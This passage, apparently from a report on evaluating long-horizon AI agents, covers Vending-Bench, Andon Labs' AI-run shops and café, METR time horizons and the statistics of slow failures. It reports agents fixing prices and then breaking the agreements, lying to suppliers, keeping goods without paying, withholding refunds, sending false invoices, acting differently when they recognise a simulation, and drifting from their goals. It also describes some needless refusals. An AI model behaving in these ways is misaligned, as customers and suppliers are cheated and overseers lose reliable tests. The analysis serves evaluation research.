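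However, an agent can complete every daily task competently without ever trying to grow the business. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. After subtracting the initial $500, that is about $171 a day, compared with $41 for GPT-6 Astra. The estimate is of what a good strategy could earn, not what a typical person would. It suggests that agents miss much of the available profit, which a business builds by finding better suppliers, testing prices and putting early earnings into goods that sell.

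Missed opportunities are hard to find in a log of the run. If an agent never contacts a cheaper supplier, for example, the log shows no error or complaint as a result. The loss appears only in comparison with a better strategy, so testers can see it by using the $63,000 estimate but not by running the same agent for longer.

### Competition in the Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. They can undercut each other's prices or make deals, so the test includes opponents that may have their own plans.

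In the Arena game of July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) summarised. Sol gave up one cent of its 65-cent margin to take customers from both rivals. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reported that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in all. That article attributes Opus 5's $11,182 to the broken agreements, but Andon Labs' leaderboard lists the same figure as the model's average when it runs a machine alone, without competitors.

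In September, GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. It averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 and $7,930 for the others. All three deceived suppliers, but none colluded on prices. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 earned about a quarter less when competing than when running alone, and Opus 5.5 earned about an eighth less. Four games are too few to show much about how an agent copes with a patient rival.

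An agent may also use a slow-acting strategy against a competitor. Petersson quotes Claude Fable 5's reasoning about "locking him into a dependent relationship" in which the agent would control another operator's supplies. This fits the definition used here because the agent would benefit only after the other operator had lost its alternatives. An operator that looked only at this week's prices would have little reason to refuse.

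### What the final balance leaves out

A balance on day 365 shows how much money the agent has, but not how it got the money or what it owes. While running a vending machine, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund but did not send it. Its reasoning went back and forth, considering the risk of bad reviews and noting that "every dollar counts", before it decided to concentrate on finding cheaper suppliers. The agent had considered later consequences and judged them too small to matter, so a longer planning horizon would not necessarily have changed its decision.

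The September models mistreated suppliers in different ways. Opus 5.5 made up histories of past prices and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of keeping quiet when a supplier sent the same shipment twice. The consequences of such conduct would reach a real business at very different times:

| Conduct | Gain before scoring stops | When the business might pay for it |
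|---|---|---|
| Withholding a refund | A few dollars | Weeks later, if the customer stops buying or complains |
| Keeping goods without paying | The full price of the goods | When the supplier stops deliveries or goes to court |
| Lying about other suppliers' prices | Cheaper stock | When the supplier finds out, which may be never |
| Breaking a price agreement | Extra sales | Within days, if rivals cut their prices too |
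| Fixing prices with rivals | A higher margin | Years later, if the authorities investigate |

Unpaid goods are the clearest case of a cost after day 365. A buyer valuing the business would use something like

value = cash + saleable stock − unpaid debts + expected future profit.

Vending-Bench 2 scores only the money the agent holds at the end of the year. Keeping $500 of goods without paying for them therefore raises the score by up to $500 plus the profit from selling them, even if the supplier is certain to collect the debt in January. Like a training episode that stops without bootstrapping, the score assigns no value to the state in which the agent leaves the business. The original Vending-Bench used a net-worth score that included an estimate of the stock's value, though a poor one.

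The cut-off also changes which decisions raise the score near the end of the year. An order placed on day 360 lowers the score by the cost of any stock still unsold five days later, so an agent that knows the date should let the machine run empty, much as the Hopper robot dived forwards at the end of its episode. The agent also has less reason to keep its customers. If a regular customer brings in $1 of profit a week, an agent that loses one by withholding a $3.50 refund is not worse off until the fourth week. In the last three weeks of the year, withholding the refund therefore raises the score even if every cheated customer leaves.

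Running the simulation for longer would expose these costs only if the simulation included them. In the original version, the sales formula had no term for how the agent had treated earlier customers. If Vending-Bench 2 uses a similar formula, withholding a refund would never reduce sales, however long the simulation ran. Price-fixing harms customers, who pay more from the first day, but it may never hurt the business. An agent that fixed prices could therefore score well even on a perfect measure of long-run profit. Testers have to look for such conduct directly, as Andon Labs does by reading the agents' emails and reasoning.

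If the approaching end of the year encourages misconduct, agents should withhold more refunds in December than in January. Counting refunds by month would be an easy way to check. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts more weight on training, arguing that models misbehave when training has rewarded misconduct and then find ways to justify it to themselves.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models but earned less money. It still joined price cartels, though less often. Its honesty may have reduced its profit, or its lack of business training may explain the lower score. Either way, a developer who compared only the balances would have preferred Opus 4.7, which was less honest.

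### Slow losses in real shops

A simulation can't show how real customers respond to a badly run shop. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's office to find out how well a model could work for days or weeks without human help.

Claudius came closer to a slow failure than the early simulated agents had. Employees talked it into a series of small discounts. When somebody pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees entitled to the staff discount, it announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it resumed within days. It also passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. Both faults were visible in single conversations, so someone reading the messages could have noticed them long before they showed up in the accounts.

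Andon Labs soon had more machines in other companies' offices. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven installed machines with total sales of more than $14,000, though sales alone don't show whether they made a profit. Petersson says the machines hardly worked at first, worked fairly well about six months later, and then became too easy to run, so the company moved on to larger businesses.

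A café in Stockholm opened in April 2026 with an agent called Mona as its manager and human baristas behind the counter. Running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mona spent $15,000 with suppliers and took in $9,000, a loss of about $6,000 before fixed costs. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes a post by Andon Labs saying that Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. When a customer claimed to have a 99% discount, Mona explained how to get the barista to apply it.

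The café's whole budget fell by much more than $6,000. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reported in June that a screen on the wall showed 18,486 kronor left of the original 300,000 (about $28,000) after less than three months. Most of the difference presumably went on set-up, rent and wages, which a better manager would also have had to pay. Andon Labs' chart shows a steep drop in mid-April, around the opening, followed by ups and downs, so even the $6,000 was not mainly a slow loss.

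Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 around the start of June, and results improved modestly. Petersson warns against reading much into the comparison, since Gemini had to manage the rush of publicity at the opening. GPT-5.5 may also have inherited supplies that Gemini had paid for. When Nextgov's reporter visited, the screen named GPT-5.5, there were no cinnamon buns, and most of the menu was unavailable. Buying less improves a café's profit immediately, but disappointing customers reduces it later. One visit is weak evidence that this was happening, but a month of accounts could not rule it out.

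GPT-5.5 was harder to fool but more reluctant to try things. It refused to give something free to an influencer who claimed 17,000 followers and offered publicity in return, an exchange that Petersson thought worthwhile. Asked to justify the opening hours, it concluded that they were ideal because the café had no sales outside them, even though the café had never been open outside them. An agent that reasons like this will never discover a better schedule, however many years of sales data it collects.

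Agents based on successive Claude models ran a shop in San Francisco. Between 4 March and 22 June 2026, its bank balance fell from about $100,000 to $66,612. The dashboard lists rent as the cause of the largest drop, which did not depend on the agents' decisions. The shop made 512 sales worth $17,194, and the agents' tokens cost $15,744, or 92% of revenue. It was still losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

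One employee's lateness there fits the definition of a slow failure better than the bank balance does. The employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts before the agent fired them. The agent was slow to respond partly because the staff handbook had dropped out of its working memory, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), which cites a report in Time magazine. A manager could reasonably overlook any one late arrival. To notice the pattern, the agent needed a running count and a rule to compare it with, but it had lost the rule along with the handbook.

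Andon Labs also runs radio stations whose AI presenters choose the music and try to earn money. The station run by Claude Opus 4.8 attracted the most listeners, about 60% of the total by late June, and companies paid it for advertising. A chart of its daily accounts from mid-May to late June shows that it spent money almost as soon as it earned it, much of it on new songs. Petersson considers this poor long-term investment. But songs can be an investment if they bring in listeners, and a station with so little income may have few better uses for it. Determining whether the spending was wasteful would require comparing the station's later income with that of a similar station that saved its money.

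### Three days with real money

Some trials with real money are so short that doing very little is the best strategy. In December 2026 Andon Labs published Make Me a Million-Bench, in which each of three models started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. They ran for 77 hours, as Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reported. All 15 lost money. The results on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* give these totals:

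| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All three agents ended with less than the $1,000 they started with. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it spent the least. Fable 5.2 found nearly all the customers, and some of its spending might have brought in revenue in a later month, or might only have increased the loss. A new business usually spends money before it earns any, so three days of accounts mostly measure how much each agent spent.

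Success at staying active in Vending-Bench 2 may not carry over to open-ended work. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven models $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything. Almost all chose to spend most of the time asleep, one for more than 40 hours without a break. Another sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done. Unlike agents running a vending machine, which have something obvious to do every morning, these agents had to find work for themselves.

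### Simulations that agents recognise and trials nobody can repeat

Andon Labs can run a simulated year many times, but the agent may realise that the customers aren't real. Fable 5 considered not paying a customer who had asked for a refund, on the grounds that "customers are part of the simulation anyway". This result is hard to interpret because the same model might pay a real customer, in which case it is more honest than it appears in the simulation. A model that suspects a safety test might instead behave better than usual, and the test would then miss a fault.

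Real businesses avoid this problem, but each one runs only once. Nobody can restart the Stockholm café in the same April, with the same newspaper coverage and GPT-5.5 in charge from the first day. Even a difference of several thousand dollars between two managers could come from the weather, the season or a single large order.

As a compromise, Petersson proposes copying a real business at a chosen moment, with the agent's full history, and continuing the copy as a simulation. Andon Labs tried this after its Gemini radio presenter played "Erika", a marching song of the German army under the Nazis, at a listener's request. The company replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time. A model that refuses 25 times might still agree in up to about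 11% of cases, but 25 replays are far more informative than one incident.

According to Petersson, the copies greatly reduce signs that the agent recognises a simulation, especially in the first few turns, when almost everything it can see is real. This makes them suitable for testing a single decision, such as the song request. But a slow failure may take hundreds of turns to develop after the copy is made, and by then simulated customers and suppliers have replaced much of the real history. The method should work better for decisions that depend on a long past. For example, testers could copy the San Francisco shop on the morning of the employee's tenth late arrival and count how often each model identifies the pattern of lateness.

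## Whether current agent evaluations can catch slow failures

Andon Labs can follow a shop for months, but most tests of AI agents stop when the agent submits its work. The best-known measure of progress on long tasks comes from such tests, so its evaluation horizon is the end of the task, however long the task is.

### How METR measures long tasks

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, rates an agent by its *50% time horizon*, the length of task at which the agent has an even chance of success. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains it. METR pays people to attempt each task as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two, four and eight hours give a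 task length of four hours. An agent attempts every task six times.

METR then fits a curve to the agent's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's public data and give the original form of the curve as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fit chooses α and β separately for each agent. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is

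t = 2^(α/β).

With t in minutes, values of α = 5.7 and β = 0.6 would give a 50% horizon of 2^9.5 minutes, or about 12 hours. On the same curve, the agent would succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 2.4 hours, and 99% of the time only at tasks of less than four minutes. The 99% figure is uncertain, because Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 30 minutes are barely harder for AI systems than tasks of two minutes, which a straight line in log₂ t cannot capture. METR doesn't report 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Still, an agent with a 12-hour horizon can't be relied on to work for 12 hours without something going wrong.

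"Human time" also needs careful interpretation. The people METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without background knowledge, as a new employee or freelancer would, so someone who already knew the project would often be faster. According to Nguyen and Fithian, about four people typically attempt each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

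The estimates are weakest for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, describes a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set. The intervals show why:

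| Model | Published | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | January 2026 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | January 2026 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By March 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking the 12 hours literally. Once an agent solves nearly every task, few failures remain to show where its success rate falls to one half, so small choices in the analysis matter more. METR's *impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

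The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any one model's figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

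In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow from 16 hours to 40 in less than five months. Timing people on such tasks is expensive because four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of skilled work. Evaluators will probably keep estimating how long people need for the longest tasks.

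### What happens after the agent submits

An agent in one of these tests works until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or tokens. A program then usually scores the result, and nothing that happens to the work afterwards can change the score. The coding agent that copied a block of code would still pass, even on a task that would take a person a year.

Long tasks catch slow failures that appear before the agent submits its work. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems, so a bad early decision can ruin the rest of the attempt. It excludes bundles of separate jobs, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. A long time horizon is therefore good evidence that an agent can keep its decisions consistent for the length of a task.

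METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program checks it. Part of that gap may reflect future problems, because an experienced reviewer can object to code that passes its tests but will be hard to change. The November update relied more on such judgements. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Expert scores can account for future problems only if the experts foresee them, and the approval in MONA has the same weakness.

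### How many turns benchmarks last

Another way to compare tests is by the number of turns an agent takes. A slide in Petersson's talk gives these figures:

| Benchmarks | Turns |
|---|---|
| MCP Atlas, τ²-bench, OfficeQA | 10 |
| OSWorld, Toolathlon, BrowseComp, FinanceAgent | 30 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, typical Terminal-Bench tasks | 75 |
| APEX-Agents, hard Terminal-Bench tasks, cybersecurity and science tasks | 175 |
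| Vending-Bench 2 and Vending-Bench Arena | 2,000 |

This is an informal comparison from a company that promotes long tests. Petersson had Claude make the chart and said he had not surveyed every benchmark. But the gap is wide enough that moderate errors would hardly matter. In the 500-step example, only the tests in the last row would still be running when the loss occurred.

The number of turns in a test is a poor guide to how much delay it covers. Vending-Bench 2 simulates a year in 2,000 turns, or about five and a half turns a day, and the consequences of each order appear within the same run. An agent could also spend 2,000 turns on one afternoon's work. To judge whether a test can catch slow failures, testers need to know how much time passes in the environment after a typical decision, and whether that decision affects anything in the environment.

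### How little a clean record shows

Suppose testers run an agent 100 times for two hours each and see no failures. What they can conclude from those 200 hours depends on how the agent's *hazard rate* changes over time. The hazard rate is the chance that the agent fails in the next hour if it has not failed yet.

If the hazard rate is a constant h, the chance of seeing no failures in 200 hours is e^(−200h). Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the results leave plausible at 95% confidence:

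h = ln 20 / 200 ≈ 0.015, or 1.5% an hour.

An agent with that hazard rate would fail 15 times on average in 1,000 hours of work, if restarted after each failure. Left alone for 100 hours, it would have a 78% chance of failing at least once. Lowering the limit to 0.1% an hour would take about 3,000 hours without a failure, or 1,500 two-hour runs.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that testers notice every failure and that each run is independent evidence. If testers notice only half the failures, the limit doubles to 3% an hour. Repeating one task also provides less evidence than running different tasks. METR found that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third and failed every time at another third. An agent could therefore complete one task a hundred times without failing and still fail every time at a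 different task.

The calculation must also use the hours the agent spends running. METR's horizons measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Six runs of a task that takes a person 16 hours might contain 96 hours of human work but only 20 or 30 hours of observation.

A constant hazard rate is in any case a strange assumption for slow failures, which develop because something accumulates. A common alternative is the *Weibull* distribution, in which the chance of surviving to time t without a failure is

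S(t) = e^(−(t/c)^k).

The scale, c, sets how long failures typically take to appear. The shape, k, sets how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant when k = 1, rises when k is larger, and falls when k is smaller. With k = 3 and c = 100 hours, the chance of failing within a two-hour run is (2/100)³, or eight in a million. The probability that all 100 short runs would pass is 99.92%, even though 63% of these agents would fail by hour 100.

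Total testing time is therefore less important than how testers divide it. With 200 hours to spend, their chance of seeing at least one failure would be:

| Test plan | Constant hazard, 1.5% an hour | Rising hazard, k = 3 and c = 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 runs of 2 hours | 95% | 0.08% |
| 10 runs of 20 hours | 95% | 7.7% |
| 4 runs of 50 hours | 95% | 39% |
| 2 runs of 100 hours | 95% | 86% |

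Nobody has measured a shape of 3 for a real agent, and some agents may have a hazard that falls over time. For example, an agent that mostly fails while setting up a project would become less likely to fail with each hour it survived, and many short runs would then be the better test. But two-hour runs cannot show which case applies because they provide no data about hour 50, so anyone who extrapolates from them has to assume a shape.

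### Tests that vary the length on purpose

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built increasingly long versions of tasks to measure how performance changes with length. They define a task's intrinsic horizon as the fewest actions that could complete it, so repeated wrong clicks don't make a task longer. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as an extra permission check, or by joining several tasks into one. The tests covered more than 700 tasks and 3,100 recorded attempts across websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

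Success fell in all four areas, but at very different lengths. Web agents began to fail almost completely after very few extensions, and robots also declined steeply, while agents working with operating systems and databases kept succeeding for longer before a sharp drop. How the tasks were lengthened could explain part of this difference. Wang, Bai and colleagues recommend joining tasks together for the web and robots, and inserting steps for operating systems and databases. An agent that succeeds at 70% of single tasks would complete four independent ones 24% of the time, even if length itself did no harm. METR would not count four tasks joined this way as one long task.

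If an agent had the same chance of a fatal error at every step, its success rate would fall fastest at the beginning and then level off. A rate that stays fairly steady and then drops sharply looks more like the chance of a fatal error rising with each step. The curves are weak evidence for this, because one extension can add several steps and the later additions may be harder. The two models in the published curves, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, are also well behind the best current agents, for which the sharp drop would probably come later.

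Wang, Bai and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures into seven types. On 40 failed attempts, the model agreed with a human annotator much better than chance, scoring 0.84 where 1 is perfect agreement. Two human annotators scored only 0.61 with each other, so the categories leave room for interpretation. The researchers conclude that planning errors and forgotten instructions become more important as tasks get longer, and they doubt that stronger models alone will solve the problem.

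In most of these failures, the agent doesn't finish the task, but a few are slow failures as defined here. In one database example, an agent builds an early table without removing deleted records, which inflates the results of every later analysis that uses the table. In a study of deployed agents, email agents kept storing large attachments and memory files until the mail server stopped working. Each file was reasonable to keep, and a pass-or-fail check of any one email task would have found nothing wrong, but tracking total disk use would have shown the problem early.

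### Goals that drift and rules that disappear

An agent may also keep working competently while it gradually abandons what it was told to do. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, using a simulated stock-trading job. They first gave each agent an explicit goal, then exposed it to competing objectives. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. But every model drifted to some degree, and drift was correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns already in the context.

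That correlation suggests how one exception could lead to more, since an exception that an agent makes under pressure becomes part of the history it continues. It also suggests that a test may have to be long to catch drift. An agent that uses 1,000 tokens a turn needs 100 turns to fill 100,000 tokens, so most of the benchmarks in Petersson's chart would end before reaching the range that Arike and colleagues examined.

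Newer cases from Wang, Bai and colleagues concern single rules. One email agent was told never to answer requests from outside the organisation. After hundreds of turns of routine internal messages, it answered a polite request from an outsider, even though the rule was still in its context. The researchers offer this as an illustration and do not measure how often it happens.

A rule can also disappear from the context. When a long history no longer fits, the software around the model often replaces older messages with a summary, and a summary written to help with the current job may omit a safety rule that has not mattered recently. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe summaries that left out important information, and warnings about who owned certain files that were lost when old messages were cut. The San Francisco shop's agent lost its staff handbook in a similar way.

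Even a good summariser can lose a rule if it works from its own earlier summaries. If each new summary has a 95% chance of keeping the rule, the chance that the rule survives 20 in a row is 36%. A test that ends before the first summary can't detect this failure. Developers can reduce this risk by storing the rules separately and adding them back after every summary, although the email agent shows that a rule can be present and still have no effect.

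Tests for the two faults need to be long in different ways. Chen and colleagues distinguish how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can take in at once (its context window), and whether the system keeps information between steps or sessions. A short task with very large documents can force a model to summarize within a few turns, whereas a model with a very large context window may work for days without summarizing. Enlarging the window would make rules less likely to disappear in a summary but would leave them buried in a longer history. Testers who vary only the number of steps could miss either problem.

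### Running tests for longer

Testers can let each test run for longer, and the table of test plans shows how much this can help when the hazard rises. The main drawback is the time it takes. A hundred two-hour runs can finish in two hours if they run in parallel, but a 100-hour run takes more than four days however many computers the testers have. Equipment is also more likely to break during a long run. METR says that its 1,000 or so runs of a new model should in theory take about a day, but repairs and checks for cheating stretch the process to at least one or two weeks.

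It takes a year to observe a year of an agent's effects on a real business or real software. Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, a developer that tested each model for a year would still be testing it after several newer models had replaced it. The results could still reveal faults that successive models share, but they would come too late to inform the release of the tested model.

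Simulations such as Vending-Bench avoid the wait by running faster than real time, but they include only the consequences that their designers built in. Longer runs, simulated or real, would not have exposed KataGo's weakness without an opponent that played to exploit it.

### Starting from late states

Testers can also skip the early hours by starting the agent in a situation that would normally take a long time to reach. They might give it a large program that agents have already extended 50 times, a business with debts and annoyed customers, or a context window that is nearly full. Most benchmarks instead start the agent on a fresh task. METR, for example, designs its tasks to be self-contained, so that neither people nor agents need any earlier history.

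In the example with a rising hazard, an agent that has survived 98 hours has a 5.7% chance of failing in the next two. A hundred two-hour tests from that point would have a 99.7% chance of revealing at least one failure, compared with 0.08% for the same number of two-hour tests from the beginning. Testing from the later point first requires a 98-hour run, but that one run can supply the starting point for any number of short tests.

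The calculation holds only if the saved state contains whatever has been building up. A copy of only the program or the accounts will miss a danger that lies in the agent's notes or its memory of earlier exceptions. Tests started from a single saved state also share one history, so they may all pass because that run happened to go well. Testers would do better with states from many separate runs, including some that were heading for failure, but these take much more work to collect.

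An invented late state is easier to produce but less trustworthy. The agent might never have created such a mess, or might recognise that someone else did. Its failures show that it handles the situation badly, but not how often it would get there. Testers also have to know which situations to prepare, and preparing for one version of a trap may not cover the next, as with KataGo's added training positions.

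### Early-warning measures

Testers could measure something at the end of a short run that predicts later harm, instead of waiting for the harm to occur. Which measure is useful depends on how the harm develops. It could be the disk space an email agent has used, the bills a business has not paid, the earlier tests that a program now fails, or whether the agent still follows a rule it received at the start.

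These measurements are easy to take, but showing that they predict late failures takes a lot of work. Researchers have to follow many agents until the failures occur and check whether the warning came first, so an early-warning measure reduces the need for long tests only after many have been run. Plausible measures can fail this check. In the paired maintenance tests of coding agents, neither the complexity nor the size of a change predicted which later tasks would go wrong.

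False alarms are a further problem when slow failures are rare. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 runs will eventually fail, and that a warning detects 90% of them but also goes off in 10% of healthy runs. It will flag 18 runs that will fail and 98 healthy ones, so about five of every six alarms will be false. Reviewers who notice this may start to ignore the alarms.

The most serious blind spot is harm that nobody thought to measure. A language model could help by reading the full record of a run and looking for any sign of trouble. However, Wang, Bai and colleagues gave their judge attempts that had already failed and asked for the cause, which is much easier than spotting a slow failure in a run that still looks successful. Developers also have to avoid rewarding agents for a good score on the warning measure, because an agent could learn, for example, to keep disk use low by deleting files,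 which removes the warning and creates a new problem.

### Following up after the task ends

One way to catch slow failures is to keep collecting results after the agent has finished. Evaluators can record later bugs in software and the work needed to fix them, or ask people weeks after they received advice how things turned out. It is hard to tell which later events the agent caused, since programs develop bugs and people change their habits anyway.

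Google had to solve this problem for search advertisements. Showing more of them usually brings in more clicks immediately, but users who keep seeing poor advertisements learn to ignore them, which is called *ads blindness*. An ordinary A/B test lasts a week or two, so it measures the extra clicks but ends before most of the learning has happened. As a hypothetical example, if a change raised revenue by 10% at first but gradually made users 12% less likely to click, revenue would end up about 3% lower, since 1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968.

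In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) measured what users learned from advertisements separately from the advertisements' immediate effect. They showed two randomly chosen groups of users different advertisements for a long period, then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what users had learned. They found that people paid less attention to advertisements after seeing or clicking on poor ones, and more after good ones.

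The researchers then built a model that predicted the long-term effect from measurements in a short test. The model is an early-warning measure of the kind described above, and it worked because they already had the long experiments to fit it to. Google used the findings to give quality more weight in choosing advertisements and to halve the number it showed on its mobile search pages, whereas short-term clicks alone would have favoured a different decision.

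AI companies could use the same design for chat models. They could give two random groups different versions for three months, switch both groups to the same version, and compare how often people check the model's answers or ask it to make personal decisions for them. A lasting difference would show how the earlier versions had changed users' habits. Such a test could have measured effects like growing emotional reliance, which neither of OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update quantified.

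This kind of evidence takes months to collect and requires many users, some of whom receive the worse version in the meantime. Companies also need to track the same people over time, which raises privacy questions and fails when people delete their cookies or leave. If the users a chatbot has served worst stop using it, the company may miss the damage because the remaining users look satisfied. A company that follows only its own users will also miss harm to anyone else, such as the customers of a shop whose agent fixes prices or the programmer who inherits an agent's code.
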